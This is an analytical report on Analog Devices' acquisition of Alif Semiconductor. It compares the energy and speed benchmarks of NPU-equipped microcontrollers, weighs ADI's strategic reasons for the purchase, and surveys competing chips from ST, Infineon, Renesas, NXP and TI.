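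On the motor fault network, the NPUs in the MAX78000 and WE2 gave little or no advantage. The MAX78000 completed 3.9 runs per millijoule and the WE2 completed 3.1 to 3.6, compared with 3.5 for the STM32. The network is so small that these two NPUs used most of their energy preparing to run it. Only the NXP chip, which starts quickly and has little data to move, did much better, at 37 runs per millijoule. A sensor like the one on the pump motor might therefore gain little from an NPU if it wakes, runs one small network and goes back to sleep.

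Idle power matters more than any of these differences if a device runs its network only occasionally. At one run per second, the MAX78000 would use 0.9 millijoules for the run and about 13 while waiting, and the WE2 would use 1.2 for the run and 88 while waiting. With 13 milliwatts of idle power, Ulkar and Okman's keyword detector would drain the 1.11 watt-hour battery in three and a half days instead of half a year. These figures are for chips that are awake but idle. Deep sleep would reduce them greatly, but the team left the chips' sleep modes for later work.

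The power monitor took a reading every 20 milliseconds, which is longer than most of the stages, so the energy of a short stage is less certain than its duration. The idle figures are more certain. A later study by some of the same researchers took readings 100 times as often and got almost the same values for the MAX78000 and the WE2.

### How far the Himax results apply to Alif

Millar and colleagues did not test an Alif chip. The WE2 is the nearest substitute because it combines two Arm designs that Alif also uses, the Cortex-M55 and the Ethos-U55.

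Alif's U55s probably behave like the WE2's in two ways, both of which follow largely from Arm's design. The WE2's core and NPU share memory, so moving the weights takes very little time. Its U55 also needs a couple of milliseconds to start, at least with the software the team used.

The WE2's power figures do not apply to Alif's chips, because Arm supplies the design and each chipmaker decides how to build it. The WE2 drew 89 milliwatts while idle. The E4's datasheet lists 7 milliwatts for its efficient core while running, less than a tenth as much, though this compares a manufacturer's typical value with an outside measurement. The WE2 also has no U85, so its results provide no evidence about language models.

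The later study, *Towards Real-Time ECG and EMG Modeling on µNPUs* (Millar, Thangarajan and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a real product. The researchers built a network of under 300,000 parameters that reads electrical signals from the heart or muscles. The best existing models for this use attention, which neither chip's NPU supports, so the researchers replaced it with convolutions. The new network was nearly as accurate as those models on most of the tests.

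On the WE2, the NPU ran the heart network in 4.0 milliseconds, 14 times as fast as the Cortex-M55 alone, which needed 57.8. The complete job, including preparing the signal, was only 5 times as fast, dropping from 62.3 to 11.7 milliseconds, because the core still had to rescale the signal and convert it to 8-bit numbers. That took nearly as long as the network. An Alif chip with a U55 would have the same problem, since it has the same kind of core.

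### An independent test of the Ensemble E7

Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos (2025) tested an Alif chip, the Ensemble E7, in *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*. The E7 is a first-generation fusion processor with U55s and no U85, so this was not a check of Alif's figures for the E4. They ran six networks with and without the NPU and measured the current with a laboratory multimeter, using a signal from the chip to switch it on for exactly the length of each run. The energies below are converted from microwatt-hours.

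| Network | Time without NPU | Time with NPU | Energy without NPU | Energy with NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 0.14 mJ | 0.21 mJ |
| MiniResNet | 47 ms | 5.1 ms | 2.6 mJ | 0.21 mJ |
| FD-MobileNet | 74 ms | 10.7 ms | 4.5 mJ | 0.50 mJ |
| MobileNetV2 | 320 ms | 8 ms | 21 mJ | 0.40 mJ |
| SSD-MobileNet (object detection) | Did not run | 10.7 ms | – | 0.50 mJ |
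| TinyYolo (object detection) | 10,589 ms | 83.6 ms | 690 mJ | 5.0 mJ |

For TinyYolo, the NPU cut the time by a factor of 126 and the energy by a factor of 143. Dividing energy by time gives an average power of about 65 milliwatts without the NPU and 60 with it, so almost all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. SSD-MobileNet failed on the core because the core's software lacked an operation it needed.

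The digit network was slower with the NPU, and Fanariotis and colleagues attribute this to the fixed time needed to hand over the work. Their cycle counts suggest that software delays may explain part of the slowdown. The NPU was active for 38,055 clock cycles on the digits and 365,962 on MiniResNet, yet both runs took about 739,250 cycles in total. The NPU seems to have finished early in both cases and then waited for something else. Better software might therefore make the chip faster on small networks than it was in this test.

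Fanariotis and colleagues subtracted the chip's idle power before they calculated the energy. This is a fair way to isolate the energy used by one run, but it can make a chip with high idle power look efficient. In the heart and muscle study, a full run on the longer muscle recordings took 16.9 milliseconds at 33 milliwatts on the MAX78000, or about 560 microjoules, and 13.9 milliseconds at 104 milliwatts on the WE2, or about 1,440 microjoules. With idle power subtracted, the figures fall to 340 and 210 microjoules, and the WE2 appears more efficient. The E7's energies in the table also exclude idle power, so they need the same caution and should not be compared with the totals that Millar and colleagues measured for other chips.

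The E7 results make one of Alif's claims for the newer chips easy to believe. The E7 ran MobileNetV2 in 8 milliseconds, so classification in under 8 milliseconds on an E4 would be realistic, and it would be only a small advance if Alif used a similar network. Alif's claim of object detection in under 2 milliseconds is harder to reconcile with the E7 results. The E7 needed 10.7 milliseconds for the faster of its two detection networks, and the E4's U85 has the same theoretical maximum speed as Alif's large U55. A much smaller detection network could still reach 2 milliseconds.

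### Speech recognition and MLPerf Tiny

Arm has published more detail about a transformer on an Alif chip, though the timing figures come from a simulator. *End-to-end int8 Conformer on Arm* (Vilkin, Tawse and colleagues, 2026) describes training a speech recognition network that combines convolution with attention. Before quantization, the network got 6.4 percent of words wrong on a standard set of clear recordings. Alif then ran it on an E8 board, which Arm showed at the PyTorch conference in October 2025.

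In Arm's simulation, the U85 took 206 million clock cycles to process 15 seconds of speech. Vilkin and colleagues convert this to 0.206 seconds for a chip running at 1 GHz. Alif's U85 runs at 400 MHz, so the same number of cycles would take 0.52 seconds, still far less than the length of the speech. The real chip could be slower, because the simulated U85 read from external memory about 27 million times, and the E8's memory connections may be too slow for that. Arm did not give a power figure.

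MLPerf Tiny, a set of tests for small devices run by the industry group MLCommons, is the obvious way to compare speed and power use. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists five tasks: classifying pictures, detecting people, recognizing keywords, listening continuously for a wake word, and noticing faults in the sound of a toy car. Each task has a minimum accuracy. In the "closed" division, every company has to use the same neural network, so none can choose an easier one. Companies can also submit energy measurements.

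Neither Alif nor ADI took part in the two latest rounds of MLPerf Tiny. MLCommons named seven participants in version 1.2, including Bosch, Qualcomm, Renesas and STMicroelectronics. *New MLPerf Tiny v1.3 Benchmark Results Released* (2025) lists four: Qualcomm, STMicroelectronics, Syntiant and an individual, Kai Jiang. In 2026, the MLCommons working group's page, *MLPerf Tiny*, still gave September 2025 as the date of the latest results.

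A submission would show how Alif's chips compare on image and sound tasks, using known networks with known accuracy. It would not test the 36-milliwatt claim, because none of the five tasks uses a language model. Testing that claim would require Alif to publish the model it ran, the number of tokens per second and which parts its power measurement covered.

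## What Analog Devices lacked and what Alif adds

Analog Devices sold processors long before it bought Alif, and one of them already ran neural networks. Alif had two things that Analog Devices lacked: a family of low-power chips ranging from simple microcontrollers to small Linux computers, and a microcontroller with a neural processing unit (NPU) that could run transformers.

### From a slipping bottle to a tighter grip

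Suppose a robot hand is lifting a glass bottle and the bottle begins to slip, making the fingertips vibrate faintly. An object in free fall drops about half a millimeter in the first hundredth of a second and 5 centimeters in the first tenth, so the hand has to tighten its grip within a few hundredths of a second to keep hold of the bottle.

As in the motor sensor, a sensing element, an amplifier and a data converter turn the vibration into numbers. A processor runs the numbers through a neural network trained to tell a slip from the ordinary hum of the hand's motors. If it detects a slip, it signals a motor driver, a chip that supplies the much larger current a motor needs. The motor, which is the actuator (the part that acts on the physical world), then closes the fingers. Power chips give all the electronics a steady voltage.

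| Stage | Did ADI sell it before the deal? | What an Alif chip contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Yes, including tiny silicon motion sensors | Nothing |
| Amplifier | Yes | Little |
| Data converter | Yes, its largest product family | Simple converters built into the chip |
| Processor | Yes, but with gaps | Its main job |
| Motor driver | Yes | The control signal |
| Motor | No | Nothing |
| Power supply | Yes | Control of the power inside the chip itself |

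Analog Devices' *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 75,000 product versions, so a customer could already buy almost everything in the robot hand's electronics from ADI. Peddie (2026) calls Alif's contribution "the decision layer" in *ADI buys Alif's AI-native microcontrollers*. The phrase describes the processor's place in the hand well, although ADI already owned part of that layer.

Alif's chips also overlap slightly with ADI's traditional business. Like most microcontrollers, they contain converters that are good enough for a temperature reading or a battery check, so a customer building a simple device around an Alif chip may need fewer separate parts from ADI. The robot hand offers ADI more business, because detecting a faint vibration beside a noisy motor requires a more accurate converter than a microcontroller normally contains.

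### The processors ADI already had

ADI's closest product to Alif's was the MAX78000, the microcontroller that used the least energy per run in Millar and colleagues' test of image recognition. Maxim Integrated, another analog chipmaker, introduced the chip in 2020, and ADI acquired it when it completed its purchase of Maxim in August 2021 (Analog Devices, 2021).

The MAX78000's accelerator is built for convolutional networks. It has 64 small processors that work in parallel, and it keeps the network's weights in memory beside them. This avoids much of the weight traffic that can stall the U85 in an Alif chip. But the whole network has to fit in that memory. It holds about 442,000 weights of 8 bits each, or up to 3.5 million if engineers reduce every weight to a single bit, which usually lowers accuracy.

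The accelerator also limits how a network can be designed. For images, it accepts only filters that cover 3 × 3 positions or a single position. Two 3 × 3 layers in a row can replace a 5 × 5 filter because together they cover the same area, but attention has no such simple substitute. The heart and muscle network did well on most tests without attention, so doing without it matters less for some signals than it would for text.

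| | MAX78000 | Balletto B1 | Ensemble E4 | Ensemble E8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Cortex-M4 at 100 MHz, small RISC-V core | Cortex-M55 at 160 MHz | Cortex-M55s at 160 and 400 MHz | As E4, plus two Cortex-A32s at 800 MHz |
| Memory that keeps its contents without power | 0.5 MB | 1.8 MB | 5.5 MB | 5.5 MB |
| SRAM | 0.1 MB, plus about 1 MB in the accelerator | 2 MB | 9.75 MB | 9.75 MB |
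| Networks the NPU accelerates | Convolutional | Convolutional, recurrent | Convolutional, recurrent, transformer | Convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
| Runs Linux | No | No | No | Yes |
| Radio | None | Bluetooth, 802.15.4 | None | None |

The E4's permanent memory could hold about 12 times as many 8-bit weights as the MAX78000's accelerator. This overstates Alif's advantage somewhat, because the E4 must also store its program in that memory and ADI sells a larger version of the MAX78000, the MAX78002, with room for more than 2 million weights. Memory alone would probably not have justified a billion-dollar purchase.

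Alif's chips also cope better with networks that contain an unusual operation. The compiler can leave that operation to the Cortex-M55, which has instructions for working on several numbers at once. Running it there may be slow, but the engineer can often use the network as it is. On the MAX78000, engineers generally have to redesign the network to suit the accelerator, and the older Cortex-M4 is less able to run such operations.

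ADI also had some of Alif's other abilities, but on separate chips. It got ordinary microcontrollers from Maxim, some of them with Bluetooth. It also sold digital signal processors (DSPs), programmable chips built for fast calculation on a continuous stream of measurements. A DSP might remove the echo from a phone call or engine noise from a car's cabin. Some of ADI's DSPs include an Arm core that can run Linux. ADI notes that customers for its general-purpose DSPs typically write their own algorithms, which suits a company with signal-processing specialists better than one that just wants to load a trained network.

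A manufacturer planning a cheap sensor, a better one with a camera and a top model with a touchscreen would therefore have needed three quite different ADI chips. ADI's clearest gain from Alif is a range of chips that lets the manufacturer use the same kind of microcontroller core and closely related NPUs in all three products, and carry over much of its software.

ADI had been trying to make its own mix of processors easier to use. It launched CodeFusion Studio, a set of programming tools that Analog Devices (2024) called the company's first fully integrated suite of software and security products. Version 2.0 followed in 2025. According to Industrial News' *Analog Devices releases CodeFusion Studio 2.0 for AI*, it can prepare a developer's model for chips ranging from low-power edge devices to DSPs and check whether the model will work on the chosen chip. Analog Devices says it can also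 measure a network's performance layer by layer, which would be useful on an Alif chip, where a few operations left to the core can take more than half the running time.

### Roche's case for Physical Intelligence

ADI used the term "Physical Intelligence" before it agreed to buy Alif. Vincent Roche, ADI's chief executive and chair, divided AI into two generations in his fiscal 2025 letter to shareholders. The first learns mainly from text and runs in data centers. The second combines sensing, reasoning and action, and works where the data originates.

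Roche returned to this in August 2026, three weeks before the Alif announcement. LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Analog Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), shows that he spent most of his prepared remarks on power and optical chips for data centers. He then told investors that "the bigger prize may be in the second generation", and gave robotics, digital health and autonomous vehicles as examples. At the end of the call, he said customers were asking ADI to solve harder problems and "take on more of the work".

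When Analog Devices announced the purchase in September, Roche argued that AI was moving out of the data center into places "where latency, power, and trust cannot be compromised". He said ADI had long experience there in turning real-world signals into usable information. Alif would supply the digital processing, he said, and he called the result "embodied and deterministic".

In the robot hand, latency is the delay between the slip and the tighter grip. Power matters if the hand runs on a battery, and trust includes being sure that nobody has altered the software that moves the fingers. "Deterministic" normally means that a system responds in a predictable way and within a known time. An Alif chip can help with timing because each microcontroller core has its own fast memory and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the chip. But it can't ensure that the network's answers are correct, because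 a network can be predictable and on time and still be wrong.

ADI's own sales don't yet reflect the move of AI out of the data center that Roche describes. Richard Puccio, the chief financial officer, said in August that data centers accounted for 80 percent of communications revenue. That is roughly half a billion dollars for the quarter, and ADI's sales of both optical and power chips for data centers had more than doubled in a year. ADI has published no comparable figure for Physical Intelligence.

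ADI's plans also extend beyond Alif. ADI says in its annual report that it wants to develop and adapt foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that engineers can then adjust for many tasks. ADI's models would learn from physical signals instead of mostly from text. A large foundation model would not fit on an E4. ADI might train one on big computers and use it to produce small, specialized networks for Alif's chips, but it has not described such a plan.

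### Seven markets

ADI says Alif expands its "total addressable market" (all the sales it could in theory compete for) in industry, data center infrastructure, defense, energy, robotics, digital health and wearables. It did not say by how much, or which Alif chips would serve which markets, so the judgments below are based on what the chips can do.

Wearables are the easiest case because Balletto combines a small NPU with Bluetooth on one low-power chip, which is roughly what an earphone or fitness band needs. Digital health overlaps with wearables, and the weights of the heart and muscle network would take up less than a fifth of a Balletto B1's permanent memory. However, medical devices take longer to reach the market than fitness bands because the manufacturer usually needs a regulator's approval for the finished product.

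Alif's chips suit industrial sensors that produce rich signals, such as sound or camera images. They suit the simplest motor sensors less well, because the neural networks for those sensors may be too small to gain much from an NPU. ADI already has many industrial customers, and it says Alif has industrial design wins, which are evidence that the chips suit this market.

In robotics, the chips suit a single joint, fingertip or camera, but they are far too small to plan what the whole robot should do. Models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movement commonly have billions of parameters, roughly a thousand times what an E4 can store. The robot would need a much larger computer for planning, probably from another company, while Alif's chips handled fast reactions such as tightening the grip.

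Alif's chips could plausibly be used in ADI's energy products, but ADI has not said whether it plans to use them there. Roche said in August that the energy business brings in more than $500 million a year, from products such as grid monitors and battery management chips. A small neural network could check a battery's voltage and temperature for early signs of a fault. Saving milliwatts matters little, though, in a monitor connected to the grid.

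Kleiner Perkins also lists data center infrastructure among the places where such devices are spreading, but doesn't say what they do there. An Alif chip could perhaps monitor the sound of a cooling pump, or learn to recognize how a power converter behaves shortly before it fails. ADI sells technology for converters that deliver 20 kilowatts, more than 80,000 times what a fully active E4 draws, so the chip's low power use would hardly matter. Its advantage would have to be quick local decisions, small size or security.

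Defense is the least explained of the seven. An unattended sensor that spends months listening for vehicles would use Alif's strengths, and encrypted storage would help protect the model if someone captured the device. But military buyers often require chips that tolerate extreme temperatures and remain available for decades, and ADI has not said which of Alif's chips meet those requirements.

### Whether ADI needed to own Alif

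Customers could already build systems that analyze and respond in real time, although Reuters' *Analog Devices to buy Alif Semiconductor for $1.35 billion* (2026) reported that the combination would let them do so. ADI's sensors and converters send data over standard connections that almost any microcontroller can read. The maker of the robot hand could have bought the sensor from ADI and the processor from Alif or one of its competitors, and connected the two on a circuit board.

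ADI could also have offered this combination without buying anyone. Chipmakers often publish reference designs, which are tested circuit plans with software that customers can copy, and ADI and Alif could have written several together. ADI could also have licensed the Cortex-M55 and the Ethos NPUs from Arm and designed its own chips, but this would have been slow. Alif's experienced team took about two years from its founding to its first samples, and longer to reach production. A partnership would have been much quicker and cheaper than buying Alif or designing new chips.

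The best technical argument for owning Alif is that ADI could design future chips in which its converters deliver data in exactly the form the NPU needs. In the heart test on the Himax chip, running the network took only about a third of the total time, so such a design could in principle make the job almost three times as fast. Ulkar and Okman found a similar imbalance in the energy needed to recognize spoken words.

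Two independent companies could design such a pair of chips together, but each would have to reveal its plans years in advance and spend money on a part that was worth much less without the other. Owning Alif also removes the risk that a competitor might buy it after ADI had done its share of the work. Alif was a private company, and its venture capital investors would eventually want to sell.

Circuits designed together don't have to share one piece of silicon. Accurate analog circuits often work best with large transistors that tolerate higher voltages, while processors benefit from small ones. Roche said in August that ADI uses manufacturing processes from about 6 micrometers down to 3 nanometers. ADI could put an analog chip and an Alif processor in the same package, or sell them as a matched pair.

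Software may bring results sooner. If ADI adds Alif's chips to CodeFusion Studio, a developer could set up the sensor, the converter and the neural network in one program. Adding them will take some work, because the MAX78000 and Alif's NPUs need networks in different forms and use different compilers. ADI could have supported a partner's chips without buying the company, but it has more reason to maintain the software for years if it also earns the profit on the chips.

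ADI's ownership also makes Alif look like a safer supplier. A factory may use the same sensor for 15 years, so a sensor maker will hesitate to build one around a chip from a startup that could run out of money. ADI has been in business since 1965 and says its analog products typically have long lives. An ADI-branded reference design would not have given buyers the same assurance, which may matter more to cautious industrial and medical customers than any difference in speed.

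Alif also gains access to ADI's sales force, which together with its distributors covers about 50 countries. Kleiner Perkins argues that the two companies can reach a scale that would have taken years to build independently. As an investor in Alif, it has an interest in praising the sale, but its argument is reasonable for a company as small as Alif. ADI may gain too. Engineers often choose a processor early because so much software depends on it, so a salesperson present at that point has a good chance to suggest ADI's sensors and power chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Analog Devices will pay $1.35bn for edge AI chipmaker Alif Semiconductor*, points out that a microcontroller sells for only a few dollars, so these additional sales could matter a good deal.

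ADI's purchase of Maxim offers some evidence of how long this takes. When ADI announced the deal, it expected $1 billion in benefits from combining the companies. Roche said in August 2026 that ADI would reach about $700 million this year and pass $1 billion in 2027, six years after the deal closed. He listed this among ADI's sources of growth, so he probably meant extra sales. ADI can evidently get more out of a company it buys, but Maxim was far larger than Alif and already sold analog chips to similar customers. The benefits from Alif will be smaller and may not come any faster.

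Relying on a single supplier simplifies support for the customer, because ADI can no longer attribute a failure, such as the robot hand missing a slip, to another company's processor. But it also leaves the customer more exposed if ADI raises prices or runs short of chips. Alif's use of Arm's designs limits this risk, since the customer could move some of its software to another maker's Arm chip.

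Many of ADI's analog customers use other companies' processors and will keep using them. ADI risks losing sales to these customers if its best sensors work properly only with Alif's chips, but customers have less reason to choose Alif if the sensors work equally well with any processor. ADI will probably keep its standard parts compatible with other processors and design only a few specialized products to work more closely with Alif's. That would protect its main business but limit what it gains from owning the processor.

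On balance, ADI did not need to own Alif to put its sensors and Alif's processors in the same device. Ownership makes more sense as a way to reassure cautious customers and to design chips together over many years, though both benefits depend on what ADI does next.

### Plans since the purchase closed

When Analog Devices completed the purchase in November, it repeated the list of seven markets, and Roche again described the result as Physical Intelligence. The company announced no new products, dates or steps for combining the two businesses. It did not say whether CodeFusion Studio would support Ensemble and Balletto, or whether it would keep developing the MAX78000 alongside them. It published a joint logo with the announcement, so the Alif name may stay in use for a while.

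ADI has not named the people who will run Alif either. Kazerounian, the co-founder and president, spoke in the September announcement about what "we" could do with ADI, which suggests he expected to be involved, but ADI gave neither him nor Ali a future title. ADI was more specific earlier in the year, when it agreed to buy the power-chip maker Empower Semiconductor. Electronics Media's *Analog Devices Empower Semiconductor Acquisition Strengthens High-Density AI Power Technology* (2026) reported that Empower's chief, Phillips, would continue to lead his technology inside ADI.

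The omission may mean nothing, since companies often settle such roles privately. But it matters more at Alif than it would at a company with an older product line, because ADI paid partly for a team that knows how to design the next generation of these chips. ADI listed the loss of key staff and integration difficulties among the deal's risks, as buyers routinely do.

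## Competing chips and other companies' purchases

Alif began sampling microcontrollers with NPUs in 2021. By the end of 2026, five of the largest microcontroller makers sold them too: STMicroelectronics (ST), Infineon, Renesas, NXP and Texas Instruments (TI). Alif's second-generation chips have more built-in memory than these rivals' closest products, and an NPU that can run transformers. ST's closest product has a higher theoretical speed than Alif's chips.

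### Alif and five rivals

| Chip | NPU | NPU's designer | Rated GOPS | Memory on the chip | Accelerates transformers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alif Ensemble E4, E6, E8 | Ethos-U85 and two Ethos-U55s | Arm | 204 (U85), over 450 in total | 9.75 MB SRAM, 5.5 MB MRAM | Yes | On sale |
| ST STM32N6 | Neural-ART | ST | 600 | 4.2 MB RAM | Designed mainly for convolutional networks | On sale in high volumes |
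| Infineon PSOC Edge E84 | Ethos-U55 and NNLite | Arm and Infineon | At most 205 for the U55 (calculated) | 6 MB SRAM, 0.5 MB permanent | Not on the U55 | On sale |
| Renesas RA8P1 | Ethos-U55 | Arm | 256 | 2 MB SRAM, 1 MB MRAM | No | Shipping since July 2025 |
| NXP MCX N94 | eIQ Neutron | NXP | 4.8 | 0.5 MB RAM, 2 MB flash | NXP claims it for the Neutron line as a whole | On sale |
| TI MSPM0G5187 | TinyEngine | TI | TI quotes a speedup instead | 0.03 MB SRAM, 0.13 MB flash | Too little memory | Launched March 2026 |

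STMicroelectronics rates its NPU at 600 GOPS, almost three times the rating of Alif's U85. This is a theoretical maximum. The NPU has nearly 300 multiply-accumulate circuits, and STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6* lists a clock of 1 GHz, which gives about 300 × 2 × 1 billion = 600 GOPS. ST also advertises 600 times the machine learning performance of its earlier high-end microcontrollers. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART Accelerator overview*, this compares theoretical maximums, 600 GOPS for the new chip and 1 GOPS for the old one, so a real network may gain much less.

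ST claims an average of 3 trillion operations per second per watt. At that efficiency, the NPU would draw about 200 milliwatts at full speed. The E4 draws 231 milliwatts with all its cores and NPUs working, so the two chips probably use similar amounts of power, though ST's figure appears to cover only the NPU.

The Renesas RA8P1 uses the Ethos-U55 NPU, as Alif does. Renesas (2025) rates its U55 at 256 GOPS and Alif rates its large U55 at 204, because Renesas runs it at 500 MHz and Alif at 400 MHz. The RA8P1 also has a 1 GHz Cortex-M85, which is faster than any of Alif's microcontroller cores. All About Circuits notes that this core runs the operations the NPU can't. Those operations should therefore delay a network less than they would on an E4.

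All four versions of Infineon's PSOC Edge have NNLite, Infineon's own small accelerator, but only the E83 and E84 also have an Ethos-U55, according to Avnet's *Infineon PSOC Edge microcontrollers*. The table's figure for the U55 assumes that Infineon chose Arm's largest version. A version half that size would reach about 102 GOPS at the same 400 MHz.

NXP's rating of 4.8 GOPS is less than a hundredth of ST's. NXP's *MCX N94, N54, N53, N52 and N24* calls the NPU the Neutron N1-16 and gives a clock of 150 MHz. If the 16 is the number of MACs per cycle, the maximum is 16 × 2 × 150 million = 4.8 GOPS, which matches the rating. However, an NXP chip with this NPU was by far the most efficient at running the small motor fault network in Millar and colleagues' test.

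Texas Instruments (TI) is aiming at the same kind of job. In *TI expands Microcontroller Portfolio and Software Ecosystem to Enable Edge AI* (2026), it claims that a microcontroller with its TinyEngine NPU can run a model up to 90 times as fast as a similar one without an NPU, using less than a hundredth of the energy. TI's ready-made examples include detecting motor faults, electrical arcs and abnormal heartbeats. CNX Software's *Texas Instruments MSPM0G5187 and AM13Ex MCUs integrate TinyEngine NPU* (2026) gives a starting price of $2.45 each in orders of 1,000. For the sensor on the pump motor, a cheap chip like this could be a more serious rival to Alif than the much faster STM32N6.

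*Edge AI Compute in MCUs*, by the American wireless chip maker Silicon Labs, argues for small accelerators, partly because a faster NPU does not reduce the energy used to prepare the signal. Silicon Labs sells such accelerators and so has an interest in the argument, but the heart and muscle study supports it.

Most of the NPU launches of 2026 extended the technology to other products instead of replacing the chips in the table. In February, ST put its NPU into a car microcontroller, the Stellar P3E, as Hertz (2026) reported in *STMicroelectronics Claims First Automotive MCU with Edge AI Acceleration*. The STM32N6 and PSOC Edge were still their makers' main NPU microcontrollers in November and December, when Peddie reviewed them in *STMicroelectronics brings neural inference into microcontrollers* (2026) and *Infineon pairs dual NPUs for edge AI* (2026).

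### What the extra memory is worth

The standard version of MobileNetV2, the image network from the E7 test, has about 3.5 million weights, which take up 3.5 megabytes at 8 bits each. They fit in an E4's permanent memory with 2 megabytes left for the program, but the permanent memory of the Renesas, NXP and TI chips is too small for them.

The STM32N6 has no permanent program memory, so a product needs a separate flash chip to store the network. The STM32N6 could copy the weights into its 4.2 megabytes of RAM when it starts, but that would leave only 0.7 megabytes for the picture, the network's intermediate results and the rest of the software. It could also read some weights from the flash chip while running the network, which is slower. Infineon's E84 has more RAM but would still need the flash chip.

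PSOC Edge can run AI without external memory, as Peddie writes, but only if the network and the program together fit in half a megabyte. The heart and muscle network is probably small enough.

Alif has a clear advantage for networks of roughly 2 to 5 megabytes, because it can save the customer a memory chip and the energy used to read from it. Smaller networks would leave much of an E4's memory unused, and for larger ones Alif's customers need external memory too. Engineers can also shrink many image networks to fit a cheaper chip, though this loses some accuracy.

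The German trade magazine article *Die NPU zieht in den Microcontroller* (Pereira Martins and Kobylinska, 2026) points out that no datasheet shows whether a particular neural network will fit a chip's memory, time and energy limits once engineers include its inputs, intermediate results and the product's other software. A customer has to try its own network on each chip.

### Licensing an NPU or designing one

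Alif and Renesas license an NPU from Arm, while ST, NXP and TI design their own. Infineon does both. ADI now does too, because it had already designed the MAX78000's accelerator before it bought Alif.

Kazerounian explained Alif's choice in Flaherty's *Alif ships first Ethos U85 AI microcontroller*: "I don't believe in proprietary AI architectures as the ecosystem is less." The ecosystem is the compilers, example networks and trained engineers already available for a design. He gave the same reason in New Electronics' *Alif Semiconductor integrates Arm's Ethos U85 NPU into its Ensemble microcontrollers*, and also cited speed and efficiency.

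The argument for licensing an NPU from Arm is strongest for a small company. Suppose an NPU's compiler and tools need 50 engineers at $200,000 a year each, or $10 million a year. That would be $2 per chip for a company that sells 5 million chips a year, a large part of the price of a microcontroller, but only 2 cents per chip for a company that sells 500 million. Arm spreads this cost over all its customers. Alif also gained transformer support without inventing the circuits for it.

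A large company can afford to design its own NPU and adapt it to its products. ST can build Neural-ART with 72 to 2,304 MAC circuits, so it could make a version eight times as fast as the one in the STM32N6. TI puts TinyEngine both in chips with Arm cores and in its C2000 family, which uses TI's own processor design, according to Texas Instruments (2026). Arm's Ethos NPUs are meant to work with Arm cores, so they would not suit the C2000 well.

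The drawback of Alif's choice is that its rivals can buy the same license. When Arm improves its compiler, Renesas and Infineon benefit too. None of the five rival chips in the table has a U85, which gives Alif a head start, but rivals could catch up. Arm announced the U85 in April 2024, and Alif published test results from its own version 16 months later, in August 2025. A rival that already uses the U55 might take about as long.

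### What rivals could copy

Arm delivers an NPU as code that describes its circuits. The chipmaker uses software to turn the code into an arrangement of transistors, then connects the NPU to the memory, the cores and the power supply. Alif did this work itself. Kazerounian told Flaherty that Alif did not use Corstone, Arm's ready-made combination of cores, NPU and supporting circuits, because it had its own secure enclave and system of power regions.

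Rivals could put as much memory on their chips as Alif does, but the chips would be larger and more expensive. SRAM typically needs six transistors for each bit, so Alif's 9.75 megabytes take roughly half a billion transistors, while Renesas's 2 megabytes take about 100 million. Both companies also use MRAM. The arrangement of Alif's memory is harder to copy from a specification, because it depends on many decisions about which circuits may read which areas at the same time.

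Flaherty reports that an Alif core draws as little as 27 microamps per megahertz, which agrees with the E4's datasheet. NXP states about twice as much for the MCX N, 57 microamps per megahertz, and its older type of core generally does less work per cycle. The difference largely disappears in deep sleep, where the E4 draws 3.6 microamps while preserving 256 kilobytes of memory and the NXP chip draws 6 microamps while preserving 512. These are the makers' own figures, but they suggest that Alif's advantage is greatest in devices that listen continuously.

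Infineon, like Alif, uses a small section of the chip to wake a larger one. It pairs a low-power Cortex-M33 with NNLite to listen for a spoken wake word, and a faster Cortex-M55 with the Ethos-U55 for heavier work. Alif's chips also draw little current partly because their manufacturing process puts a thin insulating layer under the transistors to reduce leakage. STMicroelectronics (2026) lists a process of the same type among those it will use for future STM32 chips.

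Alif was already shipping chips in volume when ADI agreed to buy it, according to Peddie. Customers who use a chip for several years find faults that the maker's tests missed, and the maker can fix them or publish workarounds. A rival can gain this experience only by shipping its own chips, not by buying a license. However, the five companies in the table have far more experience than Alif with microcontrollers in general.

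Alif planned to extend its lead with a faster U85. Kazerounian mentioned versions capable of 0.5, 2 and 3 trillion operations per second, and Flaherty reports a planned improvement of up to 12 times, which would be about 2.4 trillion. A faster U85 would help with images and speech but do little for language models, because slow memory limits their speed. Kazerounian said Alif did not want to put 32 or 64 megabytes of memory on the chip, so generating text faster would require a faster connection to external memory. ADI now has to decide whether to fund these plans.

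### Why customers rarely switch

The trained network is one of the easiest parts of a product to move to another chip. ST's tools accept TensorFlow Lite, Keras and ONNX, which are common neural network file formats, and Alif's also accept TensorFlow Lite. An engineer can usually keep the original network and convert it again for the new NPU, but needs to retest its accuracy and speed.

The rest of the software is harder to move. The motor sensor needs code that reads the data converter at exact intervals, controls the radio, puts the chip to sleep and installs updates securely. Much of this code depends on circuits that differ between chipmakers, even when their chips use the same Arm core. The new chip will also have different pins, so the company has to redesign the circuit board and test the sensor again for radio interference and reliability.

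The car industry grades safety requirements from ASIL-A, the least strict, to ASIL-D. EconoTimes' *STMicroelectronics Is Sampling Three STM32A Lines for Cars, Industry and Robots* (2026) reports that ST lists one of its new chips for ASIL-B and another for ASIL-D. A brake maker that has proved its product safe with one chip would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another.

Makers of consumer products switch microcontrollers more readily than makers of industrial products because they usually sell more units and so recover the cost of switching sooner. If switching costs $500,000 and the new chip saves $1 per unit, a company that sells 50,000 motor sensors a year needs ten years to recover the money, while an earphone maker that sells 5 million units a year needs about five weeks. ADI's many industrial customers are therefore likely to be slow both to adopt Alif's chips and to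 replace them later.

ST is trying to make it even easier for customers to stay with its chips. In November 2026 it announced a single STM32 platform for industry, cars and robots, with shared Arm cores and programming tools, so that customers can reuse their software from one chip to the next. Customers have samples of the first three chips for cars and safety-critical systems, the largest of which has up to 12 megabytes of memory. ST has not estimated how much time or money this would save.

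A newcomer's best opportunity comes when a customer needs something its present chip can't do. A company that adds a camera or speech recognition to a product often has to choose a new chip and rewrite some of its software anyway. If it picks Alif, the difficulty of switching chips that used to protect ST or NXP begins to protect Alif, possibly for the ten or fifteen years that the product stays on sale. Alif's early design wins could therefore be worth more than the first orders they bring.

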